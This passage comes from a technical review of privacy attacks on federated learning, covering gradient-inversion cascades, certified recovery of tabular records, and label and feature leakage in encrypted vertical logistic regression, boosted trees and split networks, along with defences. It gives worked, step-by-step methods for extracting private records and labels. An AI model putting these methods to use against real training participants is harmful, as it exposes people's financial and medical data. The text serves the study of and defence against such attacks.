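Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi returned to isolated records and avoided the convex-hull limit. Once the server has recovered a record, it can subtract that record's contribution from every neuron. Some neurons that had two records now have only one, which the server can recover and subtract in turn. Receivers use the same process to rebuild lost data with Luby transform codes, a type of error-correcting code.

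Suppose three records are (2, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 5), and the server receives these sums:

| Neuron | Activated by | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 1 | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | (2, 3) |
| 2 | Records 1 and 2 | (4, 3.5) | 1.5 | (2.67, 2.33) |
| 3 | Records 2 and 3 | (9, 7) | 3 | (3, 2.33) |

The server proceeds as follows:

1. The ratio at neuron 1 is record 1, (2, 3).
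2. The server runs this record through its own copy of the model and finds that its sensitivity at neuron 2 is 1. It subtracts (2, 3) from that neuron's weight gradient and 1 from its bias gradient. This leaves (2, 0.5) and 0.5, whose ratio is record 2, (4, 1).
3. Record 2 has a sensitivity of 2 at neuron 3. Subtracting (8, 2) and 2 leaves (1, 5) and 1, so record 3 is (1, 5).

Isolation alone would have recovered only the first record. With subtraction, the server can also recover records inside the convex hull. After the server subtracts Dev's contribution, Ana's record is a corner of the remaining triangle, so a suitable neuron can isolate it.

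The server doesn't know the table's second column, so it has to distinguish a real record such as (2, 3) from a blend such as (2.67, 2.33). Subtracting a blend would corrupt every later step. The server also needs the record's label to calculate its sensitivities. To check whether a candidate is real and find its label, the server runs it through the model and calculates, for each possible label, the bias gradient that the candidate would have produced at the neuron.

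Suppose the model predicts three classes for (2, 3) with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and neuron 1 feeds into those classes with weights of 1, 2 and −1. The weighted average of these weights is 0.2 + 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.5. The sensitivity is this average minus the weight of the correct class, so it is 0.5, −0.5 or 2.5, depending on the class. The server received a bias gradient of 0.5, which matches the first class, so the candidate is genuine and belongs to that class. For a blend, a label would give the right value only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. Several neurons often isolate the same record, and the candidate then has to pass the test at all of them.

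### How much the cascade recovers

The test network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. For an honest-but-curious server, the average share of records recovered was:

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
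| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper describes the result as recovery of 94% to 100% on image benchmarks at batch sizes up to 128, which is right for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other image datasets. The gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at batch size 128 is probably largely due to chance, since both contain similar small photos and a record's label doesn't affect which neurons it activates. The cascade recovers the whole batch if it keeps finding isolated records, and otherwise stops early. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes, then stalled at a total of 61.

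The cascade can only start if some neurons are activated by a single record. If each record independently activated each neuron with probability one half, the chance of this happening at a given neuron would be about 1 in 10²⁸ for a batch of 100. In practice, some neurons are active for almost every image, and others only for unusual ones, such as very dark photos. The attack therefore recovers the unusual records first. In a medical dataset, these could be the patients with the rarest conditions, who are also the easiest to identify.

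A manipulating server can choose the first layer's parameters so that the number of records per neuron suits the cascade. One version needs no data and recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300 on average, and 82% of batches of 400, but only 11% of HARUS batches of 300. Another version uses one batch of similar data to set the parameters and recovered HARUS batches completely up to a size of 512. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 99.7% at a batch size of 300 and 69% at 600.

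These tests used favourable conditions. The abstract refers to an "honestly trained network", but the honest-but-curious tests used random starting weights, so they show the danger only in the first round of training. SPEAR also worked on trained networks. The computations used 64-bit numbers, whereas training normally uses 32 bits or fewer. Each subtraction passes its rounding errors on to later recoveries, so a real server might recover less of the batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave the case of clients that take several local steps to future work.

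### Tables of numbers

An attacker can usually see whether a reconstructed photo is right, but a false row in a table of incomes looks much like a real one. *No More Guessing*, by the same team as *Cutting Through Privacy*, presents an attack on tables that certifies each record it recovers. SPEAR can also verify its results, but it is limited when a table has fewer features than the batch has records, as tables often do. The new attack avoids this limit by manipulating the model and using gradients from several rounds instead of one.

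The server gives the neurons parallel boundaries that divide the records into slices. The difference between the gradients of neighbouring neurons is a weighted sum of the records in one slice. In the earlier attack by Diana and colleagues, the server kept halving each slice that contained records, but it couldn't tell whether a slice held one record or two that were close together.

The certificate comes from comparing two rounds. Between them, the server changes the last layer, so each record's weight in the sum changes by a different factor. Suppose a slice holds (2, 3) and (4, 1), and the first round gives their plain sum, (6, 4). In the next round the server divides the slice further, and the second record counts double:

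- If both records are still in the same slice, the new sum is (10, 5). This is not a multiple of (6, 4), so the server knows that it must keep dividing.
- If they are now in separate slices, the server receives (2, 3) and (8, 2). The first of these plus half the second gives (6, 4), which confirms that each slice holds one record. (With only two features, any two sums that aren't multiples of each other would pass this test, so real tables need more features than this.)

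The test requires the records within a slice to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others, but the whole batch can be much larger than the number of features.

On US census data, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's records after 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth. It can also recover the value that the model should predict, here each person's income. The earlier attack took 20 rounds, even with the best setting for when to stop dividing. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the server could not tell which were which. On a set of house sales with many similar records, the earlier attack never recovered more than 1,000, while the new one again recovered every record within 11 rounds.

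### Which systems meet the conditions

All these attacks need a fully connected layer with ReLU, and they return raw records only if that layer comes first. This design is common in models for tables but not for images. On the image network VGG16, SPEAR recovered the internal representations almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the images reconstructed from them had an LPIPS score of 0.36, far above the 0.1 that Du and colleagues treat as the limit of recognisability. The attacks also don't apply to logistic regression, which has no ReLU.

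Smooth activation functions remove the zeros but leave some of the structure. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use the fact that every neuron's ratio is a blend of the same few records. With three records, all the ratios lie in the plane through them, so gradient matching can restrict its search to that plane. For eight colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, this cuts the number of unknowns from 24,576 to 56. Bouros and Liavas report much better images in some settings, but the result is again approximate and has no certificate.

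The server must also receive each client's gradient separately and without much noise, and the cascade needs the gradient of a single step. SPEAR tolerated a little noise, still reaching about 29 decibels when the noise was about as large as a typical gradient entry. Secure aggregation is a bigger obstacle for an honest-but-curious server, because ten clients with 50 records each produce a sum over 500 records, more than any of these attacks recovered completely without manipulation. Diana and colleagues argue that a manipulating server using their attack could still recover the records from such a sum, given enough rounds, though it could not always tell which client they came from.

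The systems most likely to meet the conditions are therefore small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that train a simple network on tabular data and return a plain gradient each round. These organisations take part in every round, which suits attacks that need repeated contact. *No More Guessing* gives a banking project for detecting unusual payments and a medical project on treatment effects as examples of federated learning on tabular data, but it doesn't show that either meets these conditions. Phones are a poor fit because they typically take many local steps and may take part only once. Any client could inspect the model for signs of manipulation, although *No More Guessing* assumes that clients don't.

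Where the conditions hold, keeping the batch indices secret doesn't protect a horizontal batch. SPEAR and the cascade, unlike CAFE, infer from the gradient itself which records are in each sum. They also get all their sums from one step, so the model doesn't change between them. The remaining protection against an honest-but-curious server is the size of the batch relative to the width of the layer, and better attacks can weaken that protection after the client has sent its gradient. In 2024, SPEAR alone could not handle batches of 100 records, but a server could have stored the gradient of such a batch from a layer with 4,000 neurons and inverted it with SPEAR++ a year later.

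## Vertical logistic regression under encryption

Logistic regression has no ReLU, so its gradients lack the zeros that SPEAR and the cascading attack rely on. But in vertical learning, a party that receives the gradient for its own columns already knows the feature values in those columns, so it can use ordinary linear algebra to work out how much each record contributed. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) shows that these contributions can reveal another party's labels and sometimes its features, even when the parties encrypt the values they exchange about individual records.

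### How the encrypted protocol works

Logistic regression gives each record a score z, the weighted sum of its features, and turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Take the bank with the fraud labels and the card company with the purchases and refunds. Each can compute its own part of a customer's score, but neither knows the total. Additive encryption can't compute a sigmoid either, so the usual protocol replaces it with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. With y = 1 for fraud and y = −1 for no fraud, the gradient over a batch of s records becomes

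(1/4s) · Σᵢ fᵢxᵢ, where fᵢ = zᵢ − 2yᵢ

The coefficient fᵢ is four times the record's sensitivity. To get the gradient for its own columns, the bank needs the card company's part of each score, which it must not see. The two parties therefore proceed as follows:

1. The card company computes its part of every score in the batch, encrypts the results with its own public key and sends them to the bank.
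2. The bank multiplies each encrypted number by its own features for that customer, adds up the products over the batch and subtracts a random mask.
3. The card company decrypts the masked totals and returns them.
4. The bank removes the mask, adds the part of the sum that it can compute alone, and divides by 4s.

The card company sees only masked numbers, and the bank never sees any individual customer's partial score. They then swap roles and use the bank's key to compute the card company's gradient. Each party ends up with its own gradient unencrypted because it keeps its weights unencrypted and has to update them. In FATE's "coordinated" version, the arbiter decrypts the gradients, but the two data holders still receive their own. The basic attacks by Hu and colleagues work with or without an arbiter because they require only a party's own unencrypted gradient, plus the batch indices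 and learning rate, which both parties know.

### Solving for the coefficients

Suppose a batch contains Chloe and Ben. After rescaling, the card company's two features are (0.6, 0.8) for Chloe and (0.4, 0.1) for Ben. The company receives the gradient (0.0125, −0.11875). Multiplying it by 4s = 8 gives (0.1, −0.95), so the two unknown coefficients must satisfy

0.6 · f(Chloe) + 0.4 · f(Ben) = 0.1

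0.8 · f(Chloe) + 0.1 · f(Ben) = −0.95

The only solution is −1.5 for Chloe and 2.5 for Ben. Encryption doesn't prevent the company from finding these values, because the protocol is supposed to give it the result used in the equations.

Each feature supplies one equation and each record adds one unknown, so a third customer in the batch would leave infinitely many solutions. Hu and colleagues prove that if the features come from a continuous distribution and the batch has no more records than the party has features, the solution is unique with probability 1. The limit can be lower in a real table because some columns may add no new equation, such as a column that is the sum of two others.

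### Labels from the sign

The label contributes −2 or +2 to the coefficient, and the score contributes the rest. If the score lies between −2 and 2, the coefficient has the opposite sign to the label. Chloe's coefficient of −1.5 means fraud, and Ben's 2.5 means no fraud. The card company can infer these labels without knowing the bank's features, even if the model is inaccurate.

Scores are usually small early in training. If all weights start at zero, the coefficients in the first batch are exactly −2 or 2. Hu and colleagues also prove how long the sign rule stays valid. For feature vectors of length at most 1 and zero starting weights, it holds for about

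log 2 / log(1 + η/4)

training steps, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, this is about 278 batches. The attacker needs only one epoch to see every record once, and 278 batches of 256 cover a dataset of 27,000 customers more than twice.

Small random starting weights also leave the labels exposed if there are many features, because the random contributions to a score largely cancel. Large random weights hide the labels by making the scores large, but they slow training. Adding more parties doesn't protect the labels, since the rule depends only on the total score and any feature party with enough columns can apply it.

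The limit of 2 comes from approximating the sigmoid with a straight line. With the exact sigmoid, the coefficient always has the opposite sign to the label, so the rule would always hold. Hu and colleagues also analysed two other approximations. With a cubic curve, the attacker can rely on the rule up to 3.2 instead of 2. With three straight pieces, every non-zero coefficient reveals the label throughout training. Of these versions, the single straight line is best for the bank.

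The bank's position is worse still if it contributes labels but no features. The card company then knows every score, and only the labels, each 1 or −1, are unknown. Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, only one combination of labels fits the gradient, whatever the batch size. The proof doesn't provide a fast way to find that combination when the batch has more records than the company has features, and a batch of 40 records has about a trillion possible combinations.

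### Recovering a single hidden feature

The bank can solve for the coefficients in its own gradient in the same way. It knows the labels and its own part of each score, so it can subtract these to get the card company's part. If the card company contributes only one column, its part of each score is the hidden value times a single unknown weight, θ. All customers in a batch share this weight, so the ratio of two customers' partial scores equals the ratio of their hidden values.

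Because each epoch groups the customers into different batches, the bank can link these ratios across the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 epochs are almost always enough, where m is the number of batches per epoch. For 30,000 customers in batches of 10, that is 12 epochs.

The bank can find the scale of the values from the way θ changes during training. Suppose two customers have the hidden values 2 and 1, and θ is 0.3. The bank sees partial scores of 0.6 and 0.3, so it knows that the second value is half the first, which it calls x. If the coefficients are −1 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.8, one training step changes θ by

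−(0.8/8) · (−1 · x + 1 · 0.5x) = 0.05x

The first customer's partial score is θ times x, so it rises by 0.05x². When this customer next appears, the bank sees that the partial score has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. So 0.05x² = 0.2, and x is either 2 or −2.

The products don't determine the sign, because reversing the signs of all hidden values and of θ leaves every product unchanged. If the hidden column counts purchases, the sign is obvious because counts can't be negative. If the card company has subtracted the average from its column, the bank can't tell high values from low ones unless it knows one customer's true value.

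### Why two hidden features are harder

With two or more hidden columns, the bank still obtains each customer's partial score but can no longer separate it into its components. For example, if a customer's features are (0.6, 0.8) and the card company's weights are (0.5, 0.25), the partial score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees changes the features to (−0.8, 0.6) and the weights to (−0.25, 0.5), but the partial score is still 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

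The two versions also remain indistinguishable during training. Each step changes the weights by a combination of the customers' feature vectors, so rotating all the feature vectors rotates the weight changes in the same way. Every partial score then stays the same throughout training. Hu and colleagues conclude that infinitely many sets of features fit whatever the bank observes, and that the bank can't determine the true one. With a single feature, the only such transformation is flipping its sign, which is why the bank could recover that feature up to its sign.

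The theorem limits what this attack can recover, but it doesn't guarantee that the bank learns nothing about the features. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the bank may still learn which customers resemble each other. The theorem also treats features as arbitrary real numbers. If the bank knew how the card company scaled its data, it could reject any rotation that gave a customer a negative or fractional number of purchases. Finally, the theorem assumes that the bank doesn't know the card company's starting weights. The argument still holds if the bank knows that they are all zero, because rotation leaves a zero vector unchanged. But if the bank knew a non-zero starting vector, the argument would cover only the transformations that leave that vector unchanged. With two hidden features, these are the identity and one reflection.

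### Larger batches and the experiments

A party with a dozen columns can solve for the coefficients only in batches of up to a dozen records, and companies can easily use larger batches. A manipulating party can get around this limit because the usual encryption scheme, Paillier, has room for numbers of about 2,048 bits, while a gradient entry needs only about 64. Hu and colleagues show that a party can use the spare room to have additional sums decrypted along with the legitimate ones. The random mask keeps the other party from noticing. The attacker gets about 31 times as many equations, so it can handle batches about 31 times as large. If the number of columns is private, the attacker can also overstate it, which removes most of the remaining limit on batch size.

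The experiments tested the sign rule but did not try to solve the equations. Hu and colleagues trained two models with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, giving each party half the columns. One model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, and the other predicted payment defaults among 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients. They checked how often the sign of the coefficient matched the label. The credit data has 23 features, so each party had only 11 or 12 columns, too few for an honest-but-curious party to solve for 256 coefficients. A manipulating party could have solved for them, since 31 times 11 is 341, which is more than 256.

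On MNIST, the sign rule identified every label for several epochs, and it did so for about ten epochs longer when the weights started at zero instead of small random values. On the credit data, the rule made some mistakes with random starting weights, which were not small enough given how few features there were. The model also learned more slowly with random starting weights. Hu and colleagues see this as part of the reason most frameworks start from zero, which is also the best choice for the attacker.

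### Collusion with the coordinator

The rotation argument assumes that the bank sees only its own gradient. In *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already attacked a version with a coordinator. In their attack, the label party colludes with the coordinator and also obtains the feature party's gradient. The coordinator's private key decrypts the partial scores as well.

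The label party then knows how the other party's weights changed and how much each customer's partial score changed as a result. Suppose the weights change by (0.1, 0.2) and a customer's partial score rises by 0.22. At a later step, the weights change by (0.2, 0.1) and the score rises by 0.20. The only features that fit both changes are (0.6, 0.8). The label party recovers the features themselves, not a rotation of them, because it knows each weight change in the feature party's own columns. In general, it needs as many linearly independent weight changes as there are hidden features.

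Weng and colleagues ran the protocol in FATE on three public datasets and checked after 100 epochs whether the attacker had enough independent equations:

| Dataset | Records | Label party's features | Hidden features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (the Taiwanese card clients) | 30,000 | 13 | 10 | All features recoverable |
| Vehicle (measurements of silhouettes) | 946 | 9 | 9 | All features recoverable |
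| Breast (tumour measurements) | 699 | 10 | 20 | Attack failed |

The first two results hold for batches of fewer than 500 records and learning rates above 0.02. Larger batches and lower rates left the attacker with too few independent equations. A higher learning rate therefore helps this attack, which gets its equations from changes in the model, but hinders CAFE, where such changes spoil the equations.

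Weng and colleagues suspect that the attack failed on the Breast data because it has many features and few records. But 100 epochs should provide more than enough equations for 20 unknowns. Many of the tumour measurements may be nearly proportional to each other, which would keep the weights moving in the same few directions.

The paper describes its attacker as one that follows the protocol. The attacker's messages do follow it, but the protocol protects privacy only if the coordinator keeps its key secret. Weng and colleagues argue that collusion is realistic because one of the two companies often runs the coordinator for convenience. That company then doesn't need to persuade anyone else to share the key.

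### Boosted trees

The same paper attacks SecureBoost, an encrypted vertical version of XGBoost. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, which split records by questions such as whether a customer had more than 20 purchases. To find good questions, the label party sends the feature party two encrypted gradient values for every record. The feature party sorts the records into bins by each feature, adds up the encrypted values in each bin and returns the totals. There is no coordinator, so the label party decrypts the totals itself. If it is honest, it learns little about which record is in which bin.

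In the attack by Weng and colleagues, the label party hides identifying numbers in unused digits of the encrypted values. When the feature party sums the values in a bin, it also sums these numbers, so the label party can work out which records contributed. The added digits are too small to change the tree much. Although the paper again describes the adversary as semi-honest, this label party alters its messages, which makes it a manipulating attacker.

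The attack reveals the order of the records, grouped into bins, but not their values. With the most cautious coding on the Credit data, it marked only 1,860 of the 24,000 training records, about 8%, and placed all of them correctly for all ten hidden features. Marking more records gave more information at a lower success rate. The most records it placed correctly for any one feature was 3,156, or 47% of those marked. The densest coding placed between 5% and 27% correctly, depending on the feature and the other settings. These figures are for a single tree, and an attacker could presumably mark different records in each tree.

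An attacker who knows a few customers' full data can also estimate where the bins begin and end. For a feature with 33 bins, knowing five customers was enough to locate 11% of the bins, knowing 40 was enough for 56%, and knowing 320 was enough for all of them. For features with two or three bins, five customers were enough to locate every bin. Weng and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the stolen order and matched the original accuracy of 81.23%, however many customers they had used to estimate the bins. A tree depends only on which records share a bin, so more precise boundaries don't improve it. The stolen order therefore works as well as the raw data for training such a model, provided the attacker has it for enough records.

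### Adding noise before encryption

Hu and colleagues propose that each party add random noise before encryption, the card company to the partial scores and the bank to the partial scores combined with the labels. A party that solves the equations then gets noisy coefficients. The bank can no longer compute exact ratios, so its attack on a single hidden feature fails, and the card company often gets the wrong sign.

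The noise is normally distributed, and its size depends on the two parameters of differential privacy, ε and δ. The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and smaller values mean more noise. The parameter δ allows a small chance of exceeding this limit. Hu and colleagues use ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and set δ to 0.1. This δ is very loose, since a common choice is a value below one divided by the number of records.

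They derive the noise level from a proof of differential privacy but don't claim a formal guarantee. Differential privacy normally hides whether a record is in the dataset, and in vertical learning both parties already know this from the matching step. They use the noise only to blur the numbers. Their theorem about the label attack shows that noise reduces the number of steps for which the sign rule is certain to work, but it doesn't prove that the attack fails afterwards. The theorem also covers only the effect of noise on the model's scores, not the noise in the coefficient itself, which probably does most to stop the attack. For ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of more than 10, compared with the label's contribution of ±2.

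On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, at every noise level tested. The formula for the noise grows with the square root of the number of epochs, which cancels the benefit an attacker would get from averaging several epochs of observations for the same customer.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, after T steps with batches of s records and noise of standard deviation σ, the noise adds an error to the loss of at most roughly σ/√(sT), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a fixed σ, larger batches and longer training reduce this error. At a fixed ε, however, σ must grow with the number of epochs, and the two effects cancel here as well. A larger dataset does reduce the error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

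In the MNIST test, the model still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly at ε = 0.2, and its accuracy came closer to that of the unprotected model as ε rose. However, telling zeros from ones is one of the easiest image recognition tasks. Logistic regression normally gets over 99% accuracy on it, so a result just above 90% would mean about ten times as many errors. Hu and colleagues report similar results on the credit data.

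Weng and colleagues are more sceptical about noise. They point out that an attacker who colludes with the coordinator could still recover a noisy copy of the data and train an equivalent model on it. They also expect noise to give no protection in SecureBoost, where the attacker wants the order of the whole dataset rather than individual values.

### What the frameworks have changed

Before Hu and colleagues published their paper, FATE had added an alternative to the protocol that both papers examined. FATE's *RELEASE* notes list a two-party logistic regression without a trusted third party as new in version 1.7.0. It combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, in which the parties hold random pieces that reveal a number only when added together. For example, the two parties might hold 19 and −12 as shares of 7. Hu and colleagues mention secret sharing as another remedy for their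 attacks, since each party then holds only a random share of the gradient and has no equations to solve.

FATE still offers the older, coordinated protocol, but its current documentation describes it as less secure and advises users to choose the version without an arbiter "if possible". FATE's *Federated Linear Regression* page repeats this advice for linear regression. FATE (2024) lists only upgrades to Python and PyTorch for version 2.2.0, so that release did not withdraw the coordinated protocol.

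FATE also changed the coordinated version itself, adding shuffled batches and "masked batch data" in release 1.7.2. Even before that, users could avoid the basic attack by using large batches. According to FATE's *logistic regression*, the manual for the 1.x releases, the default batch is the entire dataset. With 27,000 customers and 12 columns, a party has 12 equations for 27,000 unknowns, and even 31 times as many equations would be far too few. The attacks by Hu and colleagues therefore mainly threaten users who choose small batches to speed up training, or whose partner can claim as many columns as it likes.

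FATE added a "complete secure mode" for boosted trees in version 1.5.0, but users have to select it. Another framework, SecretFlow, also combines the two techniques for vertical logistic regression. It protects the weights with homomorphic encryption and computes the sigmoid and the gradient inside a secure multi-party computation, so no company computes either one in plaintext.

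## Vertical neural networks that exchange embeddings

The attacks on vertical logistic regression start from a gradient summed over a batch. Parties that train a neural network together usually exchange more detailed values, with one embedding and one returned gradient for every record.

### One training step

Suppose the bank and the card company train a split network, as the insurer did with the fitness-tracker maker and the healthcare centre. Each has a bottom model for its own features, and the bank also has a top model. For each customer i in a batch of B, the card company sends up an embedding hᵢ. The bank joins it with its own embedding, runs the top model, computes the loss ℓᵢ from the label and sends back gᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ. The card company then uses the chain rule to get the gradient of its bottom model's parameters θ:

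(1/B) · Σᵢ (∂hᵢ/∂θ)ᵀgᵢ

Nobody else sees this average. CAFE needs the server to receive such averages from every party, so it doesn't apply here. The bank has the gradient of its own top model, but this gradient only combines embeddings the bank already holds.

Large batches offer no protection in this exchange, because each message concerns a single customer. The embeddings can reveal the card company's features to the bank, and the returned gradients can reveal the bank's labels to the card company. *LADSG* (2025) notes that a feature party can also infer labels from its own bottom model's outputs, without inspecting the gradients.

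### Labels from the returned gradients

The simplest top model has no parameters. Each party's embedding contains one number per class, and the bank adds the embeddings to get the class scores z. With three classes, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −log p_y = log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)) − z_y

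The derivative of the first term with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ, and the derivative of the second is −1 if j is the true class and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. iDLG uses this pattern to recover the label of a single record in horizontal learning.

Suppose the classes are no fraud, stolen card and refund fraud. For Chloe, the card company sends (1, 0, 0) and the bank's own embedding is (1, 1, 0). The scores are (2, 1, 0) and the probabilities about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Chloe's true label is refund fraud, so the bank returns (0.67, 0.24, −0.91). The only negative entry reveals the label, even though the model gives refund fraud the lowest probability.

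Besides the label, the card company learns the bank's embedding up to a constant added to all three entries. It adds 1 to the negative entry to recover the probabilities, uses their ratios to find the differences between the three scores, and then subtracts its own embedding.

*Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out that this only works if there are no layers between the embeddings and the class scores. Otherwise the top model's weights, which the feature party doesn't know, scramble the pattern. *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on a dataset of motor signals with 11 classes. An existing sign-based attack found every label when the top model only added up the embeddings, but 56% of them when it had trainable layers.

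Trainable layers offer less protection when there are only two classes. The gradient with respect to the scores is then always a multiple of (1, −1), and its sign depends on the label. If the top model is a single linear layer, all returned gradients lie along one line, with opposite directions for the two labels, so the attacker can separate the labels without knowing the weights. If one label is rare, the gradients' lengths also help the attacker. As Liu, Lou and colleagues explain, the model is usually less confident about the rare cases, so their gradients are longer.

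### Batch label inference under encryption

The parties can encrypt the embeddings and the returned gradients. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attacks a protocol in which a coordinator decrypts masked gradients, as in the bank-and-shop procedure of Yang and colleagues. A feature party therefore sees only its own gradient, averaged over the batch. The attacker is honest-but-curious and has no labelled examples, but it knows its own features and model. The top model again only adds the embeddings and applies softmax.

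Let the last layer of the attacker's model have M inputs and one output for each of C classes. Let A be the table of those inputs, with one row per record, and U the unknown gradients at the class scores, with one row per class and one column per record. Leaving out the division by the batch size, the gradient of the layer's weights is

Q = U · A

The attacker knows Q and A, so it can solve for U just as the card company solved for its coefficients in logistic regression. The negative entry in each column of U gives that record's label. The paper proves that the attacker can recover every label if the batch size is no larger than the rank of A, which is at most M.

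The limit here depends on the width of a layer that the attacker may have designed, whereas in logistic regression it was the number of columns a party held. The theorem uses only the last layer, but the attacker knows how every parameter in the network affects each embedding, so each parameter outside that layer adds a linear equation for U. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while a batch of 2,048 records with ten classes has 20,480 unknowns. If enough of the equations are independent, they fully determine the labels even for batches far larger than the theorem's limit.

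Liu, Zou and colleagues use gradient matching instead of solving the equations. For each record, the attacker starts with a random label and a random guess at the other party's embedding, and adjusts both to match the gradient it received. Deep Leakage from Gradients has to find the image as well as the label, but this attacker already has its half of every image. It also doesn't need exact values for U, only the position of the negative entry in each column. On ResNet-18 models, the attack recovered the following shares of labels:

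| Batch size | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

A batch sixteen times as large therefore protects only about 8% more of the labels. A standard ResNet-18 feeds 512 values into its last layer, so the theorem would normally guarantee full recovery at 128 records. The errors at that batch size probably come from the search, and solving the equations directly might avoid them.

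The same paper describes a replacement attack, in which a feature party swaps encrypted gradients between records without decrypting them. The network then learns to assign a chosen label to records that carry a chosen mark.

As a defence, Liu, Zou and colleagues propose that the label party train on disguised labels. A small network called CoAE turns each label into a mixture of other classes and later converts the predictions back to the real classes. With batches of 2,048 on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's accuracy from 89% to between 25% and 30%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 81.5% to about 80.5%. Another defence, which rounds gradients to a few levels but keeps their signs, left the attack's accuracy at 89%. CoAE does little against an attacker with some labelled records, who can learn how the disguised classes correspond to the real ones.

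### Label attacks that don't analyse gradients

In model completion, an attacker with a few labelled records can add a final layer to its trained bottom model and fit it to those labels. Another attack clusters the embeddings and assumes each cluster corresponds to a label. Neither attack analyses gradients, although the bottom model was trained with them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that these attacks are less dangerous than they seem. In their view, bottom models mostly extract features, and the top model does most of the mapping from features to labels. The attacks succeed, they say, because the features already fall into groups that match the labels, as images of handwritten digits do.

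To test this, the researchers gave the networks new tasks with fewer classes, such as deciding whether a digit is odd or even. Because guessing is easier with fewer classes, they rescaled the attacks' accuracy. For odd and even, they divided it by the 50% that guessing would achieve, then multiplied by the 10% for guessing among ten digits, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. On this scale, the reported accuracy of model completion on MNIST fell from 93.9% for digits to 18.7% for odd and even, and that of clustering fell from 85.5% to 17.0%.

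Undoing the conversion gives 93.3% for model completion and 85.0% for clustering, almost the same as for digits. On CIFAR-10, merging the ten classes into five raised the actual accuracy of model completion from 29.6% to 47.0%, while the accuracy of random guessing rose from 10% to 20%. Clustering did fail on house numbers, where it was slightly less accurate than guessing in two of the three new tasks. But the experiment doesn't show that these attacks generally fail.

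The paper also measures mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and finds that it falls along with the reported accuracy. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because the features can reveal at most 1 bit about a label with two equally common classes, compared with about 3.3 bits for a label with ten.

Liu, Xu and colleagues' proof that deeper layers contain more information about the label is also flawed, because it treats the label as the output of the last layer, which is the network's prediction. The true label exists before the network processes the record, so a layer can't contain more information about it than the features the network computes that layer from. Deeper layers can make the information easier to use, which would be enough to explain why clustering works better on them.

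The proposed remedy has better support. It moves the cut between the models, so that the top model gets more of the layers and the bottom model fewer. The table shows the attacks' accuracy before and after moving the cut by three layers, without any rescaling:

| Dataset | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Completion, before | Completion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
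| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 (small photos) | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The networks' own accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The change hinders clustering attacks far more than model completion attacks, which still recovered nearly two thirds of the labels or more on three of the five datasets. It therefore doesn't reduce attacks to guessing in general, although the paper's introduction suggests it does.

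Clustering also leaves the attacker with unlabeled groups. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to label them. The attacker clusters its own features, tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters, and trains a simulated model for one round under each assignment. It keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the one from the real training. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, but a faster version compares classes in pairs, and its number of trials grows only with the cube of the number of classes.

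LEA works without labelled data but needs features that cluster by label. If the top model is trainable, it also assumes that the real top model and the attacker's simulated one start with weights of the same sign. This condition may rarely hold, because common random initialisations mix positive and negative weights.

### URVFL and features from embeddings

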